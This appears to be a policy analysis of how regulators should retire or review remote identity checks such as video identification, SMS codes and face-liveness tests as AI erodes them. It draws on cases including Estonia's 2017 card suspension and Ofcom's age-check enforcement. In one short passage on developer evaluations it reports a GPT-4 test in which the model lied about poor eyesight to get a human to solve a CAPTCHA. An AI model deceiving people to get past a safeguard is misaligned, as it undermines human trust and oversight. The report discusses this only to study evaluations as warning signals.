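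The agency gave a very different method the same two-year limit. In December 2021, it approved the use of an official online ID stored on a smartphone, and Basic Tutorials, a German technology site, reports that the order ran until 21 December 2023. The method relied on a security chip, so at first it worked mainly on Samsung's Galaxy S20 phones. A cryptographic key doesn't become unreliable in the same way or at the same speed as a video of a plastic card. Two years was the most the law allowed, and the agency seems to have used it as a standard term.

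The wallet bill of July 2026 would delete section 11. This is presumably part of adapting the Trust Services Act to new EU rules, one of the bill's aims, since the EU now sets common requirements for these checks. Those requirements include laboratory tests every two years but no date on which a method loses its approval. Germany would give up its sunset clause for new methods at about the time the European standard applies.

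### End dates for text-message codes

Central banks have set firmer end dates for one-time codes sent by text message. These codes have become less secure for reasons that mostly predate generative AI. A criminal can persuade a phone company to move the victim's number to a new SIM card, intercept the message, or talk the victim into reading the code aloud. Better voice cloning makes the persuasion easier, but the weakness is that anyone who learns the code can use it.

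| Authority | Decision | Who had to change |
|---|---|---|
| Monetary Authority of Singapore, with the banks' association, July 2024 | Major retail banks to stop using one-time codes for logins within three months | Only customers who had activated a digital token on their phone |
| Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates, 2025 | Banks to end codes by text message and email by the end of March 2026 | Banks and their customers generally |
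| Bangko Sentral ng Pilipinas, June 2025 | Supervised firms to limit codes that others can intercept or obtain, within a year | Firms using them for sensitive transactions |
| Reserve Bank of India, 2025 | New authentication rules from April 2026, with text-message codes still allowed | Nobody had to give up the codes |

Singapore could set a three-month deadline because it applied only to customers who already had an active token, the replacement for the old method. They lost only a less secure way to log in. Customers without a token kept the old method for the time being, so criminals could still attack them. The Emirati deadline covers far more people and removes the method more completely, but banks had to switch over everyone who had never used their app.

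NIST classes codes sent over the telephone network as restricted but sets no end date for them. An organisation that uses them must warn users of the risk, offer an unrestricted alternative and have a plan for moving away from them. As with the knowledge quizzes, an organisation can have such a plan and keep using the codes.

### Retirement dates in cryptography

Cryptographers have the longest experience with end dates. In 2019 NIST announced that federal agencies could no longer use triple DES, an old cipher, to encrypt data after 2023. Its replacement, AES, had been a standard since 2001. In 2005 researchers described a theoretical attack on SHA-1, a function that reduces a file to a short fingerprint for signing. The next year NIST told agencies to stop using SHA-1 for signatures after 2010, a deadline it later extended to the end of 2013. In 2017, more than three years after the extended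 deadline, a team from Google and the Dutch research institute CWI carried out the first practical attack by producing two different files with the same fingerprint.

NIST could do this because cryptographers can estimate how many operations an attack needs and publish improvements to the attack long before anyone has the computing power to run it. Video identification, by contrast, remained approved for years after the first demonstrated attack. No one can yet say with comparable confidence that a face check will remain secure for another ten years.

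The end dates for today's most common algorithms came from estimates about quantum computers, which could in principle break them. A 2024 NIST draft proposed discouraging the weaker common key sizes after 2030 and prohibiting the vulnerable algorithms altogether after 2035. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed a different problem. While testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so they had existed all along. The two companies said the findings were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's newer post-quantum standards.

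Both companies brought forward their own switch to those standards from "several years out" to the first half of 2027, with critical systems due earlier. Three days before, in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), they had joined Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and Oracle in supporting the US government's call for a faster move. The statement set no common date. Firms without access to the details have to judge the urgency of the change from what the government and the two laboratories tell them.

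A published end date is best understood as the latest acceptable date. It gives everybody time to plan, but it depends on a forecast of how attacks will improve, so a regulator needs the power to bring it forward. Anthropic and OpenAI could act quickly because a replacement was available and, as far as anyone has disclosed, sound. A newer scheme may not be safer, however. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, published in July 2026, described an AI-found attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. No production system relied on HAWK yet, so nobody had to replace it in a hurry.

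The disclosures also matter for electronic IDs, the usual substitute for eroded checks. Anthropic and OpenAI did not name the affected algorithms, so the public can't tell whether they include those used on identity cards. The German card is normally valid for ten years. If Germany has to retire an algorithm on cards it issued in 2026, it may have to replace millions of them or accept them until 2036. An approval of the eID should therefore include an end date for its algorithms too, and officials should know whether they can update a card's chip before they issue it.

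### Who can use the replacement?

If no substitute is ready when an end date arrives, the regulator has two poor options, shutting people out or extending the date. For remote identification in the EU, the intended substitute is the digital identity wallet. Every member state must provide at least one within 24 months of the main technical rules entering into force, so by late December 2026. According to the German bill, Germany's wallet will be the first electronic ID on a phone to reach the level "high". But the government did not send the bill to parliament until 29 July 2026, when it noted that legislation was urgently needed to meet the deadline.

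Meeting the deadline would not ensure that people have wallets. The bill also covers wallets that do not yet have all the functions EU law requires, so a government could begin with a limited version. EY's *How to prepare your CDD and onboarding for the EU AML overhaul* tells financial firms that they must accept wallets for customer checks by 2027 and predicts "no more video calls for basic verification". That prediction is optimistic, since most German bank customers who could have used the chip card still chose the video call.

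Most adult residents of Germany could have a usable eID, because German law provides an online identity function on the national identity card, on a separate card for citizens of other EU countries, and on residence permits. But some have forgotten the PIN or never used it, and others have no phone that can read the chip. Customers who live abroad have more difficulty getting an eID. Bitkom and VATM pointed out in 2021 that some EU states had not issued any identity cards with an electronic function, and that getting a recognised eID was too much trouble for customers from outside Europe. Wallets should reduce the number of people without a usable eID within the EU, but they won't help a Brazilian student who needs a German bank account before she arrives.

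EU law also makes the wallet voluntary. Governments and firms may not exclude people who decline to use one, and other existing means of identification must remain possible. A regulator that ends video identification therefore could not make the wallet the only option, but it could comply by keeping in-person checks available at branches, post offices and elsewhere.

When many people or firms would lose access on the same day, regulators tend to postpone the deadline. The EU's requirement for strong customer authentication applied from 14 September 2019, but many online shops and card issuers weren't ready, and refusing their payments would have hurt customers and honest merchants. The European Banking Authority had already let national supervisors allow more time, and that October it set the end of 2020 as the limit for online card payments. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority postponed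 its deadline to March 2021, then to September 2021, and then to March 2022.

Firms also learn to wait from extensions like these. Suppose, using invented figures, that a bank would spend €500,000 more to be ready on time than to delay, and would lose €2 million if the date held and it was unready. The bank can expect to save money by preparing only if it thinks the chance of an extension is below 75 percent. After two extensions, it may well think the chance is higher, and if enough banks agree, the regulator will have to extend again. This suggests that a regulator should announce a date only if it is prepared to keep it for most firms.

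Ending an approval in stages makes that easier. A regulator could first stop firms from offering video identification to customers who have a working eID, as Singapore did with its tokens, and allow it for everyone else for another year or two. The German banks estimate that about 30 percent of identifications involve foreign documents and people with no eID, so the first stage could cover at most 70 percent. But attackers would notice the exception. If Ines can no longer impersonate a German resident over video, she can forge a document from a country that issues no eID. Customers still identified by video therefore need tighter limits than before, such as a low ceiling on payments until they show their papers in person.

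## Reviews triggered by capability or incidents

A regulator can commit to reviewing a method when certain evidence appears, rather than using a forecast to set an end date. A capability-triggered review begins when someone proves that a defined attack is possible, while an incident-triggered review begins only after a criminal has used the attack. BaFin's 2017 circular listed security incidents as one reason for a review, but left so much else unspecified that the review came almost two years after its fixed deadline.

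### The parts of a trigger

| Part | What the drafter has to decide | What tends to happen if the clause omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | What somebody will watch, such as fraud reports or test results | Officials argue about what counts as evidence |
| Threshold | How much of it is enough | Each new finding looks like an isolated case |
| Measurement | Who collects the evidence, and who pays | Everyone waits for somebody else to test |
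| Declaration | Who announces that the evidence has reached the threshold | The agency that knows has no power to act |
| Deadline | How soon a decision must follow | The review starts late or never finishes |
| Default | What happens if nobody decides | The method stays approved |

For video identification in Germany, BSI had the expertise to rate the method, but only BaFin and the finance ministry could restrict it. A regulator that declares a method has failed also admits that its own approval is out of date, so it has a reason to wait for more evidence. It seems better for the agency that runs the tests to declare the failure and for the regulator to decide how to respond.

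The default, meaning what happens if the regulator does nothing, probably matters most. If approval continues until somebody acts, a weak method can stay in use just because the regulator is busy. If approval ends unless the regulator acts, an administrative delay may cut off customers who have no alternative. A drafter can avoid both outcomes with a milder default, such as lower payment limits for new accounts.

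### Why fraud reports may never arrive

The German government relied on recorded fraud as its indicator in 2019. This is the most natural indicator because identity checks are meant to prevent fraud. But when an impostor passes a check, the file shows that the check succeeded, so the fraud goes unrecorded until somebody works out that the file is wrong.

Suppose criminals open 200 bank accounts in a year with manipulated video. Banks recognise media manipulation in 2 percent of these cases and put the rest down to stolen documents or to customers who lent out their names. They report 10 percent of the cases they recognise. The regulator should then expect

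200 × 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.4 reports

If the cases are independent, the chance that the regulator receives no reports is (1 − 0.002)<sup>200</sup>, or about two in three. The regulator might then reasonably conclude that nobody was using the attack. A cautious one might also wait for three reports before acting, in case the first was a mistake. The table keeps the same invented rates and varies the number of frauds.

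| Successful frauds in a year | Expected reports | Chance of no report | Chance of at least three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.4 | 67% | under 1% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 14% | 32% |
| 2,000 | 4 | 2% | 76% |

Real cases are less independent than this. One man opened 47 false accounts at ABN AMRO, and a bank that catches such a fraudster may discover all the accounts together. For the same average number of reports, this clustering makes years with none more likely, with an occasional burst.

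Compulsory reporting would help and should cost little. If banks recognised 2 percent of the 200 frauds and had to report every case they recognised, the regulator would expect four reports and would have only a 2 percent chance of receiving none. But recognition depends on how good the fakes are. If better software cut the recognition rate to 0.2 percent, the expected number would fall back to 0.4 even with compulsory reporting. A regulator that relied on the number of reports might then think the method was becoming safer when the fakes had improved.

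### Demonstrations and standing tests

In a reproducible demonstration, someone defeats the check and documents how, and a second team gets the same result. This doesn't require catching criminals. The weakness of this indicator is that it depends on volunteers. Tschirsich chose to test video identification and chose when to do it, and a researcher with less patience or a more cautious lawyer might not have tested it.

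An attack-potential threshold counts only attacks that need less than a set amount of time, skill and equipment. This partly answers the usual objection that an attack that works in a laboratory may never be profitable for criminals, who can often deceive the victim for less money. A regulator that set the limit at "moderate" could ignore a research prototype but would have to respond once a skilled video editor could carry out the same attack.

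BSI's method suits a trigger in two other ways. Evaluators count the effort of finding an attack as well as the effort of carrying it out, so publishing instructions for an attack can bring the total effort below the limit even if nobody has improved the attack. They may also rate an attack that nobody has fully carried out if the empirical or theoretical evidence is good enough, so a regulator using this method would not need to wait for the first forged identity.

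Attack potential measures only what an attack requires, so the threshold doesn't determine whether the attack is profitable. An attack that costs €2,000 would be profitable against most savings accounts but not against a library card. Setting a higher threshold for checks that protect more money can roughly account for this. The regulator can consider profitability in more detail during the review, since a trigger only obliges it to reconsider the method, and it may still decide to keep the method.

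In a standing test, a public body attacks every approved method on a schedule, whether or not anyone has complained. The test does not depend on volunteers, and its results can be compared from one round to the next. The interval between tests determines how long a new attack can go unnoticed. An attack that appears at a random moment will go unnoticed for half the interval on average. That is a year under the EU's two-yearly laboratory tests for trust services, and three months if the body tests every six months.

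A standing test can also mislead, because a laboratory that repeats old attacks will keep passing methods that newer attacks defeat. Fraud reports and outside demonstrations help testers decide what to try next, even if neither is reliable enough to trigger a review. The public body also needs legal permission to present false identities to live services unannounced, since a provider that knows it is being tested can send the session to its best staff.

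### Restricted authenticators

NIST can downgrade a login method without rewriting its guidelines. It does this by classing an authenticator, the thing a user logs in with, as restricted. Codes sent over the telephone network are the only restricted authenticator so far. The provider that manages the accounts must warn users and offer an unrestricted alternative that works at the required assurance level. Its risk assessment must address any additional risks to users and to the services relying on the login. It must also plan a migration and include the plan in the formal statement of its identity decisions. An organisation that accepts a restricted authenticator must acknowledge that the risk is likely to grow.

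NIST explains that users bear some of the risk of a weak login but have little understanding of it or control over it. If the service that relies on the login judges the risk to any party unacceptable, it must not use the method. NIST also recommends checking for warning signs, such as a recently changed SIM card, before sending a code.

These duties reduce lock-in before anyone orders a switch. The provider has already set up the alternative and planned the move, so it could comply with a later ban more easily. Agencies had made no such preparations when NIST withdrew its support for the knowledge quizzes.

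Restricting a method is also quicker than withdrawing it. NIST's *B.4 Authenticators and Verifiers* records that the agency withdrew security questions as a login method from one edition of its guidelines to the next. Withdrawing voice comparison also had to wait for a full revision, which took almost four years. NIST can also lift a restriction, since it accepts that some authenticators become more secure when the standards behind them improve.

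The mechanism is incomplete as a trigger, though. NIST says it may adjust the status of telephone codes as threats and the telephone network change, but it names no indicator, threshold or deadline. The codes have been restricted since 2017. The restricted category also covers only authenticators, so NIST could not use it for a video check at sign-up.

### The European power to suspend an eID

European law has a much stronger default. Under the consolidated eIDAS regulation on EUR-Lex, a government that has registered an eID scheme for use in other member states must suspend or revoke the scheme's cross-border authentication, or the compromised parts of it, without delay if a breach or partial compromise makes it unreliable. If the government hasn't fixed the problem within three months, it must withdraw the scheme. For digital identity wallets, the suspension also covers domestic use, and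 after three months without a fix the government must withdraw the wallets and revoke their validity.

Once a suspension begins, doing nothing leads to withdrawal. But the government that issued the eID decides whether to start one, and it has to weigh a security problem that may be invisible against a halt in public services that people will notice.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/847* (2025) lists criteria for making that decision about wallets. They include an outage of more than 12 consecutive hours, a data compromise affecting more than 1 percent of users or 100,000 people, whichever is smaller, and a direct loss above €500,000 or 5 percent of the affected provider's turnover, whichever is lower. Several criteria also cover harm that a breach "is capable of" causing, so a government can act before anyone is harmed. None of the criteria measures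 what it would cost an attacker to impersonate a user.

The criteria are only factors to consider, and the regulation's recitals state that they should not trigger an automatic suspension or withdrawal. Strict deadlines apply only after the government has acted. It then has 24 hours to block the affected wallets and inform users, and if three months pass without a remedy, it has 72 hours to withdraw them. The one outside check is that a member state that learns of a possible compromise in another country's wallet must pass the information on, and the issuing country must then assess it.

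The eIDAS certification rules come closer to a capability trigger. A certificate for an eID scheme or a wallet lasts up to five years, provided the scheme or wallet undergoes a vulnerability assessment every two years. An eID scheme's certificate must be cancelled if the provider does not fix a known vulnerability within three months. For a wallet, the regulation requires only a timely fix. Both rules apply even if nobody has exploited the vulnerability. These provisions do not cover national approvals of video identification, so the EU's firmest triggers apply to the methods that AI erodes least.

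### Estonia's card suspension of 2017

Estonia suspended most of its identity cards under national law in 2017 because of a mathematical flaw unrelated to AI. The cards joined the EU list only on 7 November 2018, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Electronic identification schemes notified pursuant to Article 9(1)* (2024), so the duty to suspend cross-border authentication did not yet apply to them.

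The cards used a chip made by the German company Infineon. Its software generated keys with a hidden regularity, which allowed an attacker to calculate a card's private key from the public one. CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2017-023* (2017) estimated that breaking a 2048-bit key would take at most 17 days and $40,300 on 1,000 rented machines, and half that on average. CRoCS's *ROCA*, the discoverers' page, gives a similar price. Breaking all the affected Estonian cards would have cost roughly $15 billion at the average price, but an attacker who wanted to sign contracts as one wealthy person would have needed only about $20,000.

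| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2017 | Czech researchers inform Infineon |
| 30 August | The researchers inform Estonia's Information System Authority |
| 5 September | The authority tells the public and describes the risk as theoretical |
| 16 October | The researchers publish a summary, and the police board sees no reason to suspend |
| 25 October | The authority releases a software update for the cards |
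| 30 October | The researchers present the full paper |
| 2 November | The cabinet supports suspension after a meeting of more than five hours |
| 3 November | The police board suspends the certificates of 760,000 cards at midnight |
| 1 April 2018 | The certificates of almost 300,000 cards that nobody has updated become permanently invalid |

Much of this chronology comes from the Estonian Information System Authority's *Estonia resolves its ID-card crisis* (2017) and the authority's first notice, *Possible Security Vulnerability Detected in the Estonian ID-card Chip* (2017).

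In September, according to the Estonian-language newspaper Vaba Eesti Sõna, the police board said that proof of a single cracked card would oblige it to void all 750,000 or so, but that the researchers' theoretical finding was not sufficient. The law it cited was more permissive, allowing the issuer to revoke a certificate if there was reason to believe that someone *could* use the private key without the holder's consent. The legislature had in effect made capability enough to permit revocation, but the officials were reading the law as requiring an incident.

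In October, the Estonian Information System Authority's *Study Summary Reveals No New Information Regarding ID Card* (2017) still quoted the police board as saying it had no reason to suspend the certificates. The board suspended them eighteen days later, although nobody knew of a cracked card. ERR News' *Government to suspend ID card certificates with security risk at midnight* explains that the full paper had shown the flaw was easier to exploit than officials had believed, and that software for exploiting it was already circulating, though nobody knew if it worked. The government's statement on ID.ee (2017) said that the threat "has become real".

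The 65 days between the warning and the suspension are hard to fault. At the end of August the authorities had no remedy, and suspending the cards would have cut doctors, officials and businesses off from services that no longer had a paper alternative. The authorities closed the public database of keys, which an attacker needed, and worked on the update. By the evening of 2 November, nearly 40,000 people had renewed their certificates, and the government reserved the first weekend after the suspension for about 35,000 people who needed the card for work. By the end of March, according to the Estonian Information System Authority's *The majority of electronically used ID-cards were renewed* (2018), holders had renewed 494,000 cards, or 95 percent of those used electronically, and the authority knew of no abuse.

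Estonia could do this because it could repair the cards remotely, with an update that switched the chips to a second type of cryptography they already contained. A regulator that suspends a video check can't send a repair to every customer's phone, so it needs to have a substitute ready before it acts.

The formal warning systems failed. Valtna-Dvořák (2020) analysed 32 interviews with 41 experts who worked on the crisis in *ROCA Vulnerability and State-Provided Electronic Identification*. The chip maker's notice did not reach Estonia in any useful form, and a notice from Austria about a card with the same chip was too general for Estonian experts to see its relevance. The decisive warning came through personal contacts with the Czech researchers. The Estonian Information System Authority's *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018) concluded that the warning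 systems suited incidents with demonstrated impact but worked badly for vulnerabilities at an earlier stage.

Valtna-Dvořák found that when Estonia warned the other member states, officials deliberately reported a threat rather than an incident, because they feared that an incident report might force them to revoke the cards. The fear proved unfounded. But if a trigger's only consequence is complete withdrawal, the people closest to the evidence have a reason to understate the problem. Milder first steps should make honest reporting easier.

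Officials also didn't know who depended on the cards. In an exercise earlier in 2017, only one institution had reported even a mild dependence on them, but the crisis revealed many more. Interviewees estimated that almost 100,000 of the affected holders had never used the electronic services, while 150,000 to 200,000 could hardly manage without them. A regulator that knows this in advance can set a strict default for the first group and a lenient one for the second.

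### Early signals from AI developers

AI developers often test new models before release for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer networks. These evaluations could warn a regulator about an attack before criminals can use it. Some early disclosures touched on identity checks more or less by chance. OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 described a test in which the model claimed to have poor eyesight to get a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA. A year later, OpenAI presented a system that cloned a voice from a 15-second sample, and recommended that banks phase out voice authentication. NIST's final ban on voice comparison came 16 months later.

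Neither disclosure required any regulator to act, and the developers' regular evaluations mostly cover other risks. OpenAI's April 2025 framework tracks biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models adds loss of control and harmful manipulation. A model that could pass a bank's video check as someone else might not fit clearly into any of these categories.

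A regulator could ask for a more specific test by giving developers a copy of a typical remote check, with the faces and voices of consenting volunteers, and asking them to report whether a new model can pass it. A pass would show that the check is vulnerable, but a failure would be only weak evidence that it is secure. Criminals may prefer a small face-swapping program that no large developer tests, or combine several tools, and developers have a commercial reason not to search thoroughly for ways their products defeat banks' checks. A sensible rule would therefore require an immediate public test after a pass, but never allow a failure to justify postponing one.

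### Planned adaptation and a model clause

Researchers on regulation call the general approach planned adaptation. In *Planned Adaptation in Risk Regulation* (2010), Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen use the term for programmes that commit in advance both to revising a rule as knowledge improves and to producing that knowledge. They looked for examples in American environmental, health and safety regulation and found few. Many identity rules, including BaFin's circular, contain at most a commitment to revise.

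American air quality standards are a leading example. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its limits every five years, with advice from an independent scientific committee. The agency has often been late. It set a standard for airborne particles in 1987 and missed the next deadline, which gave the American Lung Association grounds to sue, and a federal court ordered the agency to finish the review. The agency issued a stricter standard in 1997, and Congress then paid for a large research programme on particles to inform the next review.

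A clause for remote video and face checks could combine these elements:

1. Every six months, the cybersecurity agency shall attack each approved method, as three providers operate it, with tools that anyone can obtain. Within 30 days, it shall also try to repeat any attack that a researcher, a provider or an AI developer reports to it.
2. An attack meets the threshold if it needs no more than moderate attack potential and succeeds in at least three of 20 attempts at each of two providers, whether or not anyone has recorded a fraud.
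3. The agency shall declare within seven days that an attack has met the threshold. It shall publish the success rates but not the technique.
4. From 30 days after the declaration, firms using the method shall offer an alternative, warn customers, and limit payments from newly opened accounts to €1,000 a month.
5. Within 90 days of the declaration, the financial regulator shall publish a reasoned decision to keep, restrict or withdraw the approval.
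6. If it publishes no decision by then, the approval ends for customers who can use another approved remote method. The limits in paragraph 4 continue for everyone else.

The numbers are debatable. If an attack succeeded 5 percent of the time at all three providers, one round of tests would trigger the review about 2 percent of the time. If the attack succeeded 30 percent of the time, one round would trigger it more than 99 percent of the time. Requiring success at two providers keeps one careless firm from disqualifying a method that others operate well, though that firm should face its own penalty. The requirement also makes it harder for a vendor to eliminate a rival's method by submitting a demonstration that works only under special conditions.

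If this clause had been in force when BSI reached its verdict on video identification in 2018, and the attack had passed the repeat tests, BaFin would have had 90 days to decide whether to keep the method. It might well have kept it, because so few people were using the eID. But from then on, new accounts opened by video would have had payment limits, and BaFin would have had to explain its decision publicly four years before Tschirsich's test.

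## Outcome-based rules and how compliance is tested

The model clause deals with a method that a regulator has already approved. Under an outcome-based rule, a check that stops working should no longer comply, but someone has to detect the failure. Current rules leave most of that job to the firm.

### Three rules compared

American banks have worked under an outcome-based rule since 2003. The current version, eCFR's *Customer identification program requirements for banks*, requires each bank to have procedures that enable it to form a "reasonable belief" that it knows each customer's true identity. In the EU, the EBA's *Guidelines on the use of Remote Customer Onboarding Solutions* (2022) have applied since October 2023 to banks that sign up customers remotely.

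The third rule, in Britain's Online Safety Act 2023, requires pornography sites and some other services to use age checks that are "highly effective" at determining whether a user is a child. The main explanation of that phrase is *Guidance on highly effective age assurance and other Part 5 duties* (2025), from the communications regulator Ofcom. A site only has to learn whether the user is an adult, but it often uses a selfie or an identity document to do this, so attackers can use many of the same tricks.

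| Rule | Required result | What the firm must show | To whom, and how often |
|---|---|---|---|
| US customer identification | A reasonable belief about who each customer is | Written procedures based on its own risks, and records of methods and results | Bank examiners, usually every 12 to 18 months |
| EBA guidelines | A remote check that is adequate and reliable, and stays so | Tests before launch, later reviews and any repairs | The national supervisor; the firm sets the review interval |
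| Ofcom's age checks | A highly effective check in practice | A written record covering four criteria, with a public summary | Ofcom, with "periodic" reviews at no set interval |

The American standard requires a bank to form a reasonable belief about who its customer is, but a reasonable belief can be false. The bank must collect a name, date of birth, address and identification number. It may then check them against documents, other sources such as a credit agency, or both. It must also plan for customers who never appear in person, and decide in advance when to refuse or close an account. None of these requirements measures how many impostors open accounts. Under the examination manual from FDIC (2024), a federal bank regulator, minor weaknesses alone do not make a bank's programme inadequate.

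The standard can still become stricter without an amendment. *Interagency interpretive guidance customer identification*, from the Treasury bureau FinCEN, tells banks to supplement the minimum requirements with checks suited to their risks. In November 2024 the bureau warned banks that criminals were using deepfakes and generated documents to open accounts. A bank that ignored the warning would presumably find it harder to argue that its belief was reasonable. But enforcement usually concerns a bank's whole anti-money-laundering programme, so it shows little about how well identity checks work.

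The European guidelines come closer to requiring a test. Before launch, a bank should test for impersonation and run the whole procedure with the kinds of customers it expects. It should be able to show its supervisor what it assessed and what it found. After launch, it should do an extra review if, among other things, it sees "a perceived increase in fraud attempts". Like fraud reports, this trigger misses attempts that the bank doesn't notice. The guidelines don't require banks to treat a published demonstration of a new attack as a trigger.

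The EBA guidelines are stricter than BSI's method about checks already completed. If a risk has materialised, the bank should review every affected customer relationship, starting with the riskiest, and consider limiting or closing them. Under BSI's method, a past check normally keeps its level. The EBA guidelines also list a first payment from an account in the customer's own name as an optional extra control. BaFin tried to make a similar payment compulsory in 2016 but gave up within weeks.

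A bank that relies on an officially registered eID at level "substantial" or "high" can treat most of the criteria as met, including the impersonation tests. This is reasonable for a chip card, but the bank would have no test of its own that could reveal a flaw like the one in Estonia's cards.

Ofcom's guidance contains the most detail on what counts as evidence. It lists seven kinds of check that Ofcom considers capable of being highly effective, including photo-ID matching, facial age estimation and credit card checks. The list is not exhaustive, and neither using a listed method nor holding a certificate guarantees compliance. The whole process has to be accurate in laboratory tests, robust in real conditions, reliable (meaning it gives consistent results from trustworthy evidence), and fair to different groups. Ofcom names suitable measurements, such as the false positive rate, but sets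 no thresholds for them.

Under Ofcom's guidance, a site can use the measured error of its facial age estimation software to set a "challenge age" and require a second check from anyone who appears younger. If the software may misjudge a 17-year-old by seven years, the site can set the challenge age at 25. As the software improves, the site can lower the challenge age without asking Ofcom to change the guidance.

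### Early results from Britain

The clearest enforcement case concerned 18 pornography sites run by AVS Group. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into AVS Group Ltd’s compliance* (2025), some of the sites had no age check and others accepted an uploaded photograph without liveness detection, so a child could upload a picture of an adult. In December 2025, Ofcom decided that this method was not capable of being highly effective and fined the company £1 million. The company then put acceptable checks on all 18 sites. A further penalty of £1,000 a day came to £8,000, which suggests the change took about eight days.

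Nobody had to amend the Act or withdraw an approval first. This is the main advantage over BaFin's circular, whose 2017 requirements stayed in force despite repeated demonstrations of their weaknesses. The case was easy, though, because it doesn't take a laboratory to show that a check without liveness detection accepts photographs. In September 2026, Ofcom (2026) fined another provider £700,000 for having no age checks and a further £30,000 for ignoring a request for information. The investigation Ofcom (2026) opened into Pornhub's provider later that month may raise the harder question of whether an existing check works well enough.

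Penalties also have to be collectable. AVS Group had paid neither the £1 million nor the £8,000 by March 2026. In *Online Safety Act*, a letter from Ofcom to a House of Lords committee, Griffiths (2026) called recovering fines from overseas sites without British assets particularly challenging. Ofcom can ask a court to disrupt a site's business in Britain, but not merely because the site has failed to pay a fine.

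Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) covers 32 services that had to answer the regulator's questions and were not a representative sample. They completed more than 69 million age checks in the second half of 2025, 23 times as many as in the previous six months. So a rule can change behaviour quickly without prescribing a method.

Whether the checks work is much less clear. Services often relied on their vendors' tests or on certificates, and fewer could show systematic testing in real conditions. Several did not seem to evaluate their process regularly. Among people who completed a check on the pornography services, the share who passed ranged from 44 to 96 percent. The variation could reflect the quality of the checks or who was visiting, and the figures do not separate the two.

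In December 2025, around one in ten people aged 15 to 17 spent time on dating services that had age checks. Ofcom concluded that the checks had had little effect on older teenagers' use. Every one of those services had used at least one listed method, so a supervisor looking only at the choice of method, rather than at children's use, would have found nothing wrong. The services have since begun adding challenge ages and liveness detection.

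The "highly effective" standard may soon apply to a different age, because the government plans to bar under-16s from some social media. Ofcom published its *Rapid assessment of highly effective age assurance at 16* in October 2026. Some methods that can show someone is 18 won't work for a threshold of 16. A credit card shows that its holder is at least 18, so a 16-year-old who is entitled to an account can't use one to prove their age.

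### What a certificate covers

Without an outside test, a firm can meet much of what these rules require by keeping good records. The rules then work like management-based ones, because nobody measures the required result. The usual solution is certification, which for remote face checks has developed separately for each type of attack.

Laboratories test for presentation attacks under ISO/IEC 30107-3, an international standard published in 2017 and revised in 2023. Testers make several kinds of fake, such as prints, screen replays and masks, and present each of them many times. They report how often the system accepts each kind and how often it rejects genuine users. Separate results for each kind matter because an average can hide a weakness. Suppose a laboratory makes 150 attempts with each of six kinds, and the system stops every attack except 18 of those with a mask. The average error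 is 2 percent, but an attacker who uses the mask will succeed 12 percent of the time.

The standard sets no pass mark and no compulsory list of fakes, so a vendor's claim to be "ISO 30107-3 compliant" is hard to interpret without knowing which fakes the laboratory used and what pass mark it applied. iBeta, an American laboratory that many vendors use, typically makes 150 attempts with each kind of fake. Its first level of testing covers cheap fakes made from ordinary materials, and its second allows more time and money.

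Injection has a separate standard, CEN/TS 18099, which the European standards body CEN published in 2024. Testers combine different ways of getting false footage into the system, such as a virtual camera or a tampered app, with different kinds of footage, such as a face swap. Five ways in and six kinds of footage make 30 combinations. The international bodies ISO and IEC have been preparing a successor, ISO/IEC 25456, which would give buyers outside Europe a common standard to ask for.

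A percentage is less informative for injection than for masks, because once an attacker finds a way past an app's defences, it may work every time until the vendor fixes it. It is more useful to know how much time and skill it takes to find the first way that works, which BSI's attack potential measures.

France certifies the whole service, which covers gaps between components that a certificate for the liveness software alone would miss. Its cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, published requirements for remote identity verification providers (PVID, in the French abbreviation) in 2021. A provider must film both the applicant's face and the identity document, and a trained operator makes the final decision with help from software. Auditors examine the organisation, laboratories attack the service, and ANSSI certifies it at either the substantial or high level.

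PVID is only partly outcome-based because it requires video and a decision by a human operator. The operator sees the same footage as the software, and people are poor at recognising good fakes. If operators eventually add little, French providers will still have to pay for them until ANSSI changes its requirements.

### What no successes in 150 attempts proves

Vendors often advertise that a laboratory made 150 attacks and none succeeded. To see what this establishes, suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Statisticians conventionally look for the value of *p* at which a clean result would occur only 5 percent of the time:

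(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> ≈ 3/*n*

This is the 95 percent upper bound. Higher success rates are possible, but a clean result would then have been unusually lucky.

| Attempts, none successful | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 150 | 2.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 900 | 0.33% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

An attack that fails in all 150 attempts could thus still work one time in 50. At that rate, someone who made 38 attempts, as the Spanish suspect allegedly did, would have a 54 percent chance of getting through at least once. Supporting a limit of one in 10,000, like the one NIST sets for confusing two people's faces, would take about 30,000 attacks. Laboratories could automate many injection attacks, but none will run 30,000 attacks with handmade masks.

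The bound also depends on the attempts being independent. Suppose the laboratory made 15 masks and used each of them ten times. If each mask either always works or never does, the laboratory has in effect tested only 15 cases, and the upper bound is 18 percent. A buyer should therefore ask how many different fakes and faces the testers used, as well as how many attempts they made.

Private retests weaken the evidence further. A system that accepts 1 percent of attacks has a 22 percent chance of rejecting all 150 attacks in a test. If its vendor could take the test three times and publish only the best result, the chance of publishing a perfect score would rise to about 53 percent. A certification scheme can prevent this by publishing the results of every test or counting failed rounds towards the final result.

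Most importantly, the calculation covers only the attacks that the laboratory tried. Suppose a product stops all 900 prints, screens and masks in its test, but a year later 40 percent of impostors use a new face-swapping tool that succeeds half the time. About 20 percent of all impostors now get in. If the laboratory repeats its original test, it will still find no successful attacks, and the vendor can truthfully advertise the same result.

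### How a fixed test restores lock-in

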